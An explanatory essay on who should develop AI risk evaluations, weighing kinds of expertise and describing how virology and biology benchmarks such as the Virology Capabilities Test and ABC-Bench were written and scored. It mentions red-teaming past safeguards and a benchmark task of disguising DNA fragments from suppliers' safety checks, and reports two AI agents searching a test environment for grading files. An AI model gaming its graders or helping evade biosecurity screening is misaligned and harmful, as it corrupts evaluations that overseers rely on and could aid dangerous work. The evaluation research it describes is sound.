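# Who should develop AI risk evaluations: domain expertise and how institutions build it

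## What developing an AI risk evaluation involves

An AI risk evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold against someone who tries to get round them. Researchers call any test of what a model can do a capability evaluation. It is also a risk evaluation when the ability could cause harm, such as the ability to help someone grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's computers. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too.

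Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

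An AI risk evaluation about viruses needs to be written by someone who knows about viruses. Whether that person should work for a government, an AI company or an independent organisation is an open question in AI policy. The answer depends partly on who has domain expertise, meaning trained knowledge of the field a risk comes from rather than of AI models.

### Developing, collecting evidence, judging

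*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three stages: developing the method and rules, using them to collect evidence, and judging that evidence. It counts evaluations of AI models as audits. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, development means choosing or writing the tasks and packaging them as software. Collecting evidence means running the model on the tasks, which can take a lot of engineering. Judging means deciding what the scores show, whether to test further and whether the company must fix something.

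Different people can do these jobs, and official guidance already treats them separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both government and the AI company. It covers how to run existing automated tests, but not how to build tests or interpret the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice of a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, also has evaluators start by selecting a benchmark. NIST says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

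In practice, developing a test is harder to separate from running it and interpreting its results. In the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that interpreting a test's results may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. Some methods also require the developer to refine the test by repeatedly working with a specific model, so the developer needs about as much access to that model as the person who runs the test. Interpretation can also begin before testing does. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe drafting the report, including the headline statements they expect to make, before they start work on the model. The choice of who develops a test therefore partly determines who can use it.

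### From a worry about biology to a scored test

Suppose a chatbot might be able to coach a beginner through laboratory work that would be dangerous with the wrong organism. Designing a test for this starts with a risk model, an account of how an AI model's ability would lead to harm and who would cause it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave the imagined attacker vague, and wants them to specify six attributes beforehand, including prior domain knowledge, money and time horizon. In this example, the attacker has no laboratory training and can follow a published protocol, but gets stuck when an experiment fails. They would normally need help from an experienced colleague, and the concern is that the chatbot could provide that help instead.

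The developer then needs a question that a test can plausibly answer. "Could this model help someone make a weapon?" is too broad, and testing it directly would be dangerous. A narrower question is whether the model, given a beginner's description of a routine experiment that failed, finds the likely cause and suggests a workable fix. The experiment can be harmless. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the work on biological evaluations can target non-sensitive abilities such as troubleshooting, and so needs no security clearance. But the harmless experiment is a proxy for the harmful one, and the AI Security Institute warns that developers have to validate such proxies carefully with domain experts. Someone who knows only about language models cannot determine whether skill at fixing the harmless experiment carries over to the harmful one, because that is a question about biology.

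The next step is to write the tasks. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who wrote hundreds of questions at the UK institute, try to avoid those that a simple internet search would answer or that a model may have seen in training, since these measure memory. They also report that questions repeatedly come out "exam-like" and unlike anything a real user would ask. Suppose a model is told that a student tried to copy a stretch of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique in teaching laboratories, and got a blank result, and is asked to name two likely causes. This is a poor question because any textbook lists the answers. A better version would describe one particular failed experiment where the textbook's first suggestion is wrong, perhaps including a misconception of the student's.

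Each question needs an answer key, the ground truth against which a grader scores the model's output. For open-ended questions, the key has to define what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the blank result, full credit might require two causes that fit the details of the case, and partial credit one. If the key requires two causes, the question has to ask for two, or the grader will mark down good answers for omitting something the question didn't ask for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually put a question and its key through two or three rounds, in which people or AI systems attempt the question and the developers revise the question and key.

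Elicitation is the part that draws most on knowledge of AI. It covers the prompting, tools and other methods that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and can include extra training on similar questions or breaking the model's safeguards. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, but testers can also easily make it look more capable, for example by putting the answer into the prompt. Testers therefore tune their methods on one set of questions and report results on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final run.

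How hard testers try to elicit an AI's capabilities should depend on the risk model. A beginner, for example, would not build elaborate tools around a chatbot. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say testers would ideally repeat the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the techniques that user could realistically obtain. In what they call a compromise, their team did it once, with as wide a range of techniques as seemed likely to help. This estimates what a highly skilled user could extract.

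The last part to develop is the scoring rule, which might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The UK team typically collects five answers per question and averages the grades, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Under this rule, a model that gets two right, two partly right and one wrong scores 0.6 on the question. Having experts grade every answer would cost too much, so another language model grades them using the answer key, and the developers check its grades against those of human experts, typically people with PhDs in the relevant discipline. When a new AI system is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts grade 50 of its answers for each question set as a check. The team measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement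 expected by chance, and typically sees values between 0.75 and 0.90 on finished question sets.

A score of 0.6 still means little without something to compare it with, so developers also put the questions to people. The baseline can come from novices with a search engine or from experts with ample time, and a model that beats the novices may be far from beating the experts. Developers also need to think about how they pay participants. When Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen offered a base rate per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some participants typed brief wrong answers to hard questions and moved on.

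### Four formats

The example above is a question benchmark, which puts questions to a model and scores the replies. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system, and checks whether it succeeds. In expert red-teaming, specialists test whether the model will give dangerous help and look for ways past its safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the strictest form, in which researchers assign participants to the two conditions at random.

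These formats measure different things. A red-teamer may get a model to produce alarming text, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-team reports rarely record what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search, so the harm the model adds goes unmeasured. Uplift studies do measure it, but in the AI Security Institute's scheme they and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, while automated tests take a few days. The institute uses the automated tests to decide where the slower methods are worth running, and advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. A high score on the troubleshooting benchmark would be a reason to examine the model further, but only weak evidence that a beginner could do anything dangerous with it.

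### Four ways to organise the work

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements for developing evaluations. A public body, such as a national AI safety or security institute, can develop them itself, perhaps consulting other government specialists. It can also hire outside experts to work alongside its staff, for instance to write a benchmark on one subject or to analyse which abilities would pose the risk. Public bodies, foundations or AI companies can instead fund academics and independent organisations to develop evaluations on their own. Finally, AI companies can write the evaluations, either voluntarily or because a government requires it. The memo lists the advantages and drawbacks as follows.

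| Who develops | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public institute alone | Information security; independence; access to classified information | Takes many resources; does little to encourage other developers |
| Institute with contracted experts | Specialised expertise; easier oversight; access to classified information | Takes many resources; costs of coordination |
| Funded third parties | Encourages other developers; replication; freedom to experiment | Less quality control and oversight; less public accountability |
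| AI companies | High levels of expertise; cost-effective | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

A company that writes the test for its own product has a conflict of interest, because it gains from an easy test. Third parties can have one too, since an organisation that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. The memo also raises this problem.

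The table lists expertise as an advantage of AI companies and contracted experts, but not of the public institute working alone or of funded third parties. In the entry for companies, "expertise" can mean knowledge of AI systems or of the fields they affect. Stein and colleagues argue that companies are best placed to understand their own systems but may need outside help to understand the effects of those systems on, for example, people's health and safety. A company can know more than anyone about eliciting answers from its model but employ nobody who can tell whether the answer about the failed experiment is right.

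### The claim about expertise

Required expertise is one of nine criteria that the memo offers for choosing a developer. Thurnherr and colleagues call it skill specificity, meaning how rare and how specialised the expertise is that an evaluation demands. Writing the questions for even a simple benchmark, they say, can take extensive knowledge of virology or misinformation. They add that public and private bodies can build expertise in a field over time if they have the resources, especially when the risk has high public salience, that is, when the public pays it attention and thinks it important. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

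1. Developing some AI risk evaluations takes specialised knowledge of the field the risk comes from, even when the format is simple.
2. Few organisations have that knowledge now.
3. Public and private bodies that lack it can build it, given money and time.
4. They build it more readily when the public cares about the risk.

The memo does not state premise 2 in quite this form, but it includes rarity in its definition of skill specificity, and its appendix says few people are proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations. Premise 3 matters most for policy. The memo recommends giving evaluations to organisations with adequate expertise, and if expertise were fixed, that would rule out any government institute without virologists. If an institute can hire virologists, a government might accept the cost and delay of doing so in exchange for independence.

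The support is thin for a claim on which so much depends. The claim is made in two sentences. The one about virology and misinformation has no citation, and the one about building expertise has a single footnote to Stein and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the memo. Their paper compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, accounting and nuclear power. In a table of idealised auditor types, they rate the competence of public bodies as "built if salient". In an appendix, they say that public bodies have historically developed the competence they needed, even when competing with private employers for talent, and cite a 2023 study of US federal agencies by Lawrence, Cui and Ho. They add that public bodies may lack niche expertise, for example in new and technically complex auditing methods, and may be unable to get it quickly. In the main text, they cite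 the same 2023 study for nearly the opposite point, that shortfalls in public bodies' capacity and competence have limited AI auditing in the past.

The paper also fits the memo's purpose less well than the footnote suggests. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how effective the regimes are or establish a causal link quantitatively. Because they lacked data, their figures on staffing and technical competence cover collecting and judging evidence but not development, which is the stage the memo is about. To estimate skill specificity for advanced AI, they use the salary of a deep-learning software engineer, which is a reasonable guide to how scarce AI engineers are but not to the supply of virologists.

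## The kinds of expertise an evaluation needs

Domain expertise is the ability, gained through training and practice in the field a risk comes from, to do that field's work consistently well. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes expertise in general in similar terms: it comes from experience and training, which distinguishes it from intelligence, and it leads to superior performance that the expert can reproduce. A quick reader who finishes a virology textbook in a week doesn't have it, and neither does a student who once got a difficult virus to grow but can't do it again.

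People often use the word "expertise" for four other things that an evaluation may need. The first is knowledge of how attackers work. For the benchmark that tests whether a chatbot can help a beginner fix a failed experiment, somebody has to know what a person with no training and little money would try, and where they would give up. A virologist who has spent twenty years in well-equipped laboratories may have little idea. The second is skill in measurement, to judge whether the benchmark has enough questions, with enough variety in difficulty, for the score to mean anything. The third is skill in elicitation, which is getting the model to perform as well as it can. The fourth, needed for some risks, is access to classified facts, such as what went wrong in an old weapons programme.

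Expertise is different from access to secrets, though the two are easy to confuse because some government specialists have both. An official can share a secret with a cleared colleague in one sentence, but nobody can teach a colleague to diagnose a failed cell culture that way.

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish some of these kinds of expertise. Their nine criteria include one for expertise in the risk, one for expertise in the method (such as in-depth knowledge of prompting or of a model's inner workings) and one for security clearances. One of their examples is an uplift study of whether a model helps people misuse public biological information. They think this study requires specific knowledge of the subject, but little technical skill and no classified material.

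*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on evaluations in regulation, lists three assumptions behind any claim that an evaluation shows a model is safe: that the developers have thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the elicitation was adequate. Identifying the threats depends heavily on knowing attackers, and adequate elicitation depends heavily on knowing AI models. Domain expertise matters most for the validity of the proxy tasks, as in the troubleshooting example. *Declare and Justify* argues that many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so having the right experts does not guarantee a sound test.

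### Knowledge that experts can't easily write down

Some of what a domain expert knows is in textbooks and published protocols. The rest is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and seldom write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell".

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers then took them through particular incidents in detail and found a range of cues, including several that no textbook or journal had described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After checking the cues with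 nurses at another hospital, researchers turned the findings into a training programme for new staff.

Tacit knowledge can be written down, but this takes work, and asking experts for their general principles is a poor way to start. This matters for evaluations because a beginner in a laboratory may be stuck on something that no textbook covers. Virologists designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, to measure this kind of knowledge.

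Written questions can test some tacit knowledge, because the answer key needs only the right answer for a particular case, not the rule behind it. A nurse can say that an infant is ill without being able to state the rule she is following, and a virologist can likewise say what probably went wrong in an experiment. Written questions can't test manual skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination. To find out whether a model helps with those, researchers have to watch people do the work.

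### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialism's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Collins himself is a standard example of an interactional expert. He spent decades among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves and could discuss the physics with them, but he could not have built a detector.

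Below both kinds is the knowledge that people get from reading. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's later classification, starts at the bottom with "beer-mat knowledge", which is like knowing how a bishop moves without being a chess player. Knowledge from a field's own literature ranks higher, but someone can read many papers and still not know which ones people in the field take seriously.

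An evaluation needs contributory experts, the people who do the work being tested, for its answer key. Collins and Evans think that in science these people probably have the better claim to judge the work, whereas art critics may be better judges of art than artists are, because people make art for an audience. Someone who has only talked about cell culture can recognise an answer that sounds right, but the cases that matter in a troubleshooting test are those where that answer is wrong.

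Interactional experts are useful elsewhere in the process, because someone has to explain to a virologist which tasks are easy for a language model, and to an engineer why a question is unrealistic. Large scientific collaborations depend on such people since, as Collins told Physics World, no expert can have every technical skill the project needs.

According to a review in American Scientist, this classification makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one, but works less well when many compete. For misinformation, a political scientist, a psychologist, a fact-checker and a doctor may each have a claim to write the test, and the distinction between doing and discussing doesn't settle which of them should.

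### People who live with the harm

*Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) argues that evaluations of AI's effects on society also need "experiential" experts, meaning people who live with an experience or are close to someone who does. Its example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who would receive cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Specialists in privacy and development worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the data. A privacy test written only by these specialists would have missed the concern of villagers, who worried about what would happen if their spouse, household or neighbours saw their data.

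The researchers got this answer only after changing their questions. At first they asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked villagers how they would feel if particular people saw it. Kahn and Kohli conclude that evaluators should ask each expert only about what that expert knows. Aeroplane passengers, for example, can tell engineers whether the seats are comfortable but not whether the wings are strong enough.

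Sociologists disagree about how broadly to use the word "expert". According to *Expertise revisited II*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2015) wanted to broaden interactional expertise to cover ordinary citizens who want a say in technical questions. Collins and Evans (2002) had drawn the line differently. They accept that people without qualifications can be experts through experience, but they separate this expertise from the political right to be heard, which everyone affected by a decision has. A victim of online fraud can say which approaches are convincing and what the damage was, and a test needs that knowledge. The same person may also deserve a say in how much fraud is tolerable, but that is a matter of political rights rather than expertise. Experiential experts have less to add on engineered viruses, where people broadly agree on the harm and the hard questions are about laboratory work.

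### When to trust an expert's judgement

Even a real expert can be unreliable on a particular question. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for showing how professionals' judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory. Intuition can be trusted, they say, only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can't tell whether their own hunches come from skill.

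Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them.

The two conditions apply to particular judgements rather than to whole fields, and within one risk area some judgements meet them and others don't:

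| Judgement | Regular environment | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Why a laboratory experiment failed | Yes; the same causes recur | Good; the next attempt works or doesn't |
| Whether code breaks into a test computer | Yes | Very good; often within minutes |
| Whether a factual claim is false | Mostly, where good records exist | Partial; corrections can come late or never |
| Whether a false story would change how people vote | Weak | Poor; many other causes act at once |
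| Whether a group will attempt a biological attack | Weak; there are few past cases | Almost none |

A virologist's answer about a failed experiment deserves much more trust than the same virologist's estimate of the chance of an attack. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among experts. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A developer who wants reliable ground truth should put the question about the experiment in the benchmark and treat the estimated chance of an attack as an assumption.

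Intelligence analysis is a disputed case. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who run expert panels at the company Forum AI, write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that, for important tasks, the field arguably meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. But Kahneman and Klein's article reports a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the professionals who perform poorly. The two positions are compatible if analysts are good at some tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein say that analysts can get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Evaluations of misuse rely on intelligence analysis largely to anticipate what attackers may do, which is closer to a long-term judgement.

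Experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and then applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same result for the same case every time. This is a reason to grade the answers in an evaluation against a detailed key instead of asking experts for an overall impression of each one.

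### Three hard cases

Suppose a respected virologist writes 50 accurate, realistic questions, and the weakest model tested gets 48 of them right and the strongest gets 49. The virologist has domain expertise but lacks skill in measurement, and perhaps some knowledge of what is hard for language models, which differs from what is hard for students. Trying out the questions on several models and replacing the easy ones would help, but hiring a better virologist wouldn't. The original 50 questions can't rank the models, but if they are a valid sample of what a beginner needs to know, they still show that even the weakest model has this knowledge.

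Suppose an AI engineer writes 50 biology questions from textbooks. The scores range from 20 to 90 per cent, the graders agree with each other, and the stronger models do better. The benchmark looks good by every statistical check, but it may measure only how well models remember textbooks. This failure is worse than the virologist's because it can't be detected from the scores. Collins and Evans also point out that textbook writers leave out the years of argument behind a result, and that scientists outside a specialism tend to be more certain about its findings than the specialists are. An engineer could therefore write a confident answer key for a question that virologists still dispute.

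The third case is an official who knows the history of biological weapons programmes in detail but hasn't worked in a laboratory for thirty years. The official knows something about attackers, has access to classified facts, and can help decide what to test, for example by pointing to the step where past programmes got stuck. Whether that step is still difficult depends on current equipment and methods, which the official isn't qualified to judge. Neither a senior title nor a PhD changes this. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism, and Kahneman and Klein add that professionals and those who observe them both find it hard to see where real skill ends.

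Each of the three cases calls for a second person with a different background, and the background needed differs from case to case. An organisation that advertises for "an expert" could hire any one of these people and still be unable to write the benchmark.

### Measuring how rare the expertise is

A government that wants to use skill specificity to choose a developer needs a way to measure it. Stein and colleagues use market salary. A job that pays more than $150,000 a year counts as high in skill specificity, one that pays between $110,000 and $150,000 as medium, and one that pays less as low. They reason that the more specific a skill is, the fewer people have it, and that scarce workers earn more. They admit that the cut-offs for measures like this one are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the industries they studied.

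Stein and colleagues did not score virologists. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Microbiologists* page makes this possible because it counts virologists as a type of microbiologist. The first four salaries in the table below are the ones Stein and colleagues took from pay websites, and the other four are the Bureau's medians for May 2024.

| Occupation | Annual pay | Score on the scale |
|---|---|---|
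| Deep-learning software engineer | $150,000–182,000 | High |
| Medical software engineer | $130,000–171,000 | High |
| Nuclear cybersecurity analyst | $122,000 | Medium |
| Credit rating analyst | $105,000 | Low |
| Natural sciences manager | $161,180 | High |
| Biochemist or biophysicist | $103,650 | Low |
| Medical scientist | $100,590 | Low |
| Microbiologist, including virologists | $87,330 | Low |

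Microbiologists would need a pay rise of about 26 per cent to score even medium. They score low in all five industries that employ most of them, from testing laboratories ($55,100) to government ($102,490), and only about the best-paid tenth earn enough to score high. The Bureau gives no separate figure for virologists, and virologists with PhDs probably earn more than the median. But biochemists and medical scientists, who typically need a doctorate, also score low. Among the scientific occupations in the table, only managers of other scientists score high.

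Pay is a flawed measure of how scarce a skill is, because demand differs between skills. Stein and colleagues themselves say that scarce skills bring higher pay "at similar levels of labor demand". If employers want 300 of the 500 people who have one skill, and 80,000 people with another skill that only 50,000 have, the second skill will pay more even though it is a hundred times more common. Technology companies compete for deep-learning engineers, while many virologists depend on research grants. In Stein and colleagues' proposed scheme, skill specificity helps to determine who has the competence for an audit or can efficiently build it. A government that used pay to score a virology benchmark would wrongly conclude that the necessary people are easy to find.

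Pay is a useful measure of what it costs to employ someone who already has the skill. A public institute can match virologists' usual salaries far more easily than those of AI engineers.

The number of qualified people is a more direct measure of rarity than pay. Thurnherr and colleagues seem to reason this way when they rate skill specificity as high for biological weapons, where they say few people are proficient in developing evaluations, and medium for cyber misuse, where expertise exists inside and outside government. Rating by pay reverses the order, with cybersecurity analysts at medium and microbiologists at low. But it is hard to decide whom to count. There were about 20,700 microbiologist jobs in the United States in 2024, but that includes people who study fungi and people who run routine tests. Far fewer have worked with one particular family of viruses. However, if specialists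 in related families could write the same questions, counting only that smaller group makes the skill look rarer than it is.

Training time shows how long an organisation would have to wait if it couldn't hire anyone. Official figures can mislead here too. The Bureau lists a bachelor's degree as the typical requirement for a microbiologist, with no previous experience. Someone who can write hard questions about failed virus experiments is more likely to have a PhD and a few years of postdoctoral research, which can easily take ten years from the start of university. But long training doesn't by itself make a skill rare, since children take years to learn their first language and everyone around them speaks it. Collins's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* therefore treats exposure to a field's tacit knowledge and the field's obscurity as separate dimensions. A workable measure of skill specificity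 would similarly record how many people could write each evaluation now and how many years it would take to train another.

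## How experts write virology evaluations

Thurnherr and colleagues gave no source for their claim that even a simple benchmark can require extensive knowledge of virology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one way to check that claim. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the test in April 2025. Jasper Götting, a virologist by training, co-led the work. The test has a simple format in which a model reads about a laboratory problem, often with an image, and picks the true statements from a list.

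### From a conference to an answer key

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how its staff recruited virologists to write the questions. They wanted people with at least a year of graduate-level research, and those who joined had nearly six years on average. The project was hard to explain in a cold email, but many virologists replied to one. Talking to dozens of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology also worked well, and 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by a co-author of the benchmark, gives the number of experts as 57, perhaps because some people's questions did not pass review.

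SecureBio needed many virologists, because each one specialises in particular methods and has got stuck on different problems. They did not have to be especially senior, since the requirement was a year of graduate research rather than a PhD.

Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods that someone could misuse and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to include. Deciding what is too hazardous also takes expertise, because someone without training in virology can't easily tell a hazardous method from a routine one.

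Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, with reviewers and question writers anonymous to each other. Next, non-experts tried to answer the questions using web search, and the staff removed any that the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. More than a third of the submissions were dropped, which gives some idea of how much expert time a test like this takes.

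The search test removes facts that a person can find on a web page, but not answers that someone could piece together from many pages. SecureBio thinks this is why models do so well, since they have learned scattered information from papers, forums and patents that no single virologist has read in full.

### What the virologists scored

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions from the areas they said they knew best. They had not written or reviewed these questions, and they could use the internet. They scored 22.1 per cent on average.

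Strict scoring helps explain why the specialists' score is so low. A person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the virologist has about a 22 per cent chance of getting the whole question right. At 87 per cent accuracy per statement, that chance rises to about 43 per cent, so small differences in knowledge produce large differences in score. Guessing rarely succeeds, since six statements allow 64 possible answers.

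OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole benchmark and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent and beat 81 per cent of them. Google released the first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024, but nobody knew it could do so until the benchmark came out 14 months later.

SecureBio points out that each answer key represents the agreement of a few virologists. It interprets the baseline as showing that individual experts are worse than expected at working out what their colleagues would agree on, while models are surprisingly good at it. If that is right, an institute can't produce a test like this by hiring one excellent virologist, who could write good questions about their own experiments but would often be wrong about other people's.

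The comparison may also slightly overstate how well the models did relative to experts. SecureBio removed questions that untrained people found easy, but didn't do the same for questions that models found easy. This kind of filtering tends to leave questions that are harder for humans than for models. It probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 20 points between specialists and o3, but it is a reason not to treat the percentiles as exact.

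### The second version

By November 2026, a new version of the test was available, at least to AI developers, with 279 questions instead of 322. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the company's model Beam on "VCT-V2", a release dated 24 July 2026 with 107 text-only questions and 172 with images. This is almost certainly the successor that SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, called VCT-2 and described as "soon to be released" in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a 2026 post he wrote with Donoughe. VCT-V2 has more text-only questions than the original, so SecureBio must have written or reworked some questions as well as removing others.

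Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the text-only questions, GLM-5.2 scored highest, with 56.4 per cent, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5 per cent. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52 per cent. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the same questions. These figures can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8 per cent, which included the questions with images.

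The strongest models are closed, and SecureBio tests some of them before release. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio's staff call OpenAI's newest flagship "highly capable" across their benchmarks. They found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. They received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Running a finished test is quick, and virologists are needed mostly before that, while the test is being written.

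### Tests that demand more of their authors

VCT measures only a single question and answer, a limit that SecureBio's Bryce Cai described in a talk. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) says each of the group's evaluations should measure one specific ability, so that a set of them can cover a route to harm. Writing the later tests requires different knowledge than writing VCT did.

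The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is the most similar to VCT. Its 100 questions also cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, but they concern human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. A general virologist might therefore lack both the understanding of the threat needed to choose the pathogens and the practical experience with those pathogens or their relatives needed to write and check the questions.

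World-Class Biology has 96 questions that require a written answer. Whoever writes a question must also write an explanation and a marking scheme, which lists what a good answer must contain and which scientific mistakes count against it. Experts score under 15 per cent, according to Mueller, because many answers depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. This also makes the questions hard to review, since a reviewer who doesn't already know the insight can't look it up.

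The table shows the expert scores that Reflection AI reports and the best score among the 13 open-weight models. It covers these tests and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark on routine laboratory knowledge. SecureBio gives some expert scores only as an upper bound.

| Test | Questions used | Experts | Best open-weight model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
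| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median under 33% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median under 31% | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Mean under 14% | 47.9% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the lowest of them scored 48.3 per cent.

*ABC-Bench*, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), tests what AI agents can do with tools. It has three kinds of task, each a step on a possible route to a hazardous piece of DNA: designing short fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from the safety checks that DNA suppliers run, and writing code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments together. A program does most of the marking, so the developers had to write their idea of a correct design as rules a computer can check. That takes a biologist who can program, or a biologist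 and a programmer who understand each other well.

Liu and colleagues applied the same requirement to the human baseline, recruiting people with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They paid $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours per task. The experts averaged 33, 22 and 20 per cent on the three tasks, and Mueller gives 24 per cent overall. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rarely refused, scored 94, 78 and 100 per cent.

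The expert scores are probably too low. Liu and colleagues explain that a biologist would normally do the two design tasks with dedicated software or by hand, and that several participants made coding errors. The 24 per cent average therefore partly reflects the participants' programming skill. Liu and colleagues also say that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and that other groups would get different results.

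Liu and colleagues then checked one task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and a list of where each item was, and wrote the robot's code. A human assistant loaded the code unchanged and passed any error messages back to the model. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the score predicts laboratory performance for one well-documented procedure, with the materials already in place. Across the models in the main test, scores were lowest on disguising fragments, a task with no published protocol, which Liu and colleagues did not try in the laboratory.

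Tests for agents also need authors who know how agents behave. When Reflection AI ran two of the ABC-Bench tasks, Beam and Inkling 1T searched the test environment for files that might reveal how the grading worked. They found nothing useful, but a biologist who had never worked with agents might have left the answers in the environment.

The newest of these tests, ABLE, covers AI systems built for biology, such as those that design proteins. It measures whether a general-purpose agent can plan and carry out work with these systems that would alter a pathogen. Its writers have to know the specialised systems as well as the biology. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that agents use the protein-design systems effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently over a long series of steps. SecureBio keeps ABLE for independent assessments and doesn't license it openly.

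### Novices in a real laboratory

The commentary in AI Frontiers uses the VCT scores to argue that the chance of someone deliberately releasing a virus will rise by orders of magnitude if chatbots give hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had. This assumes that a person with no training can turn a model's answers into working laboratory practice. Uplift studies can test that assumption in a way that troubleshooting questions can't.

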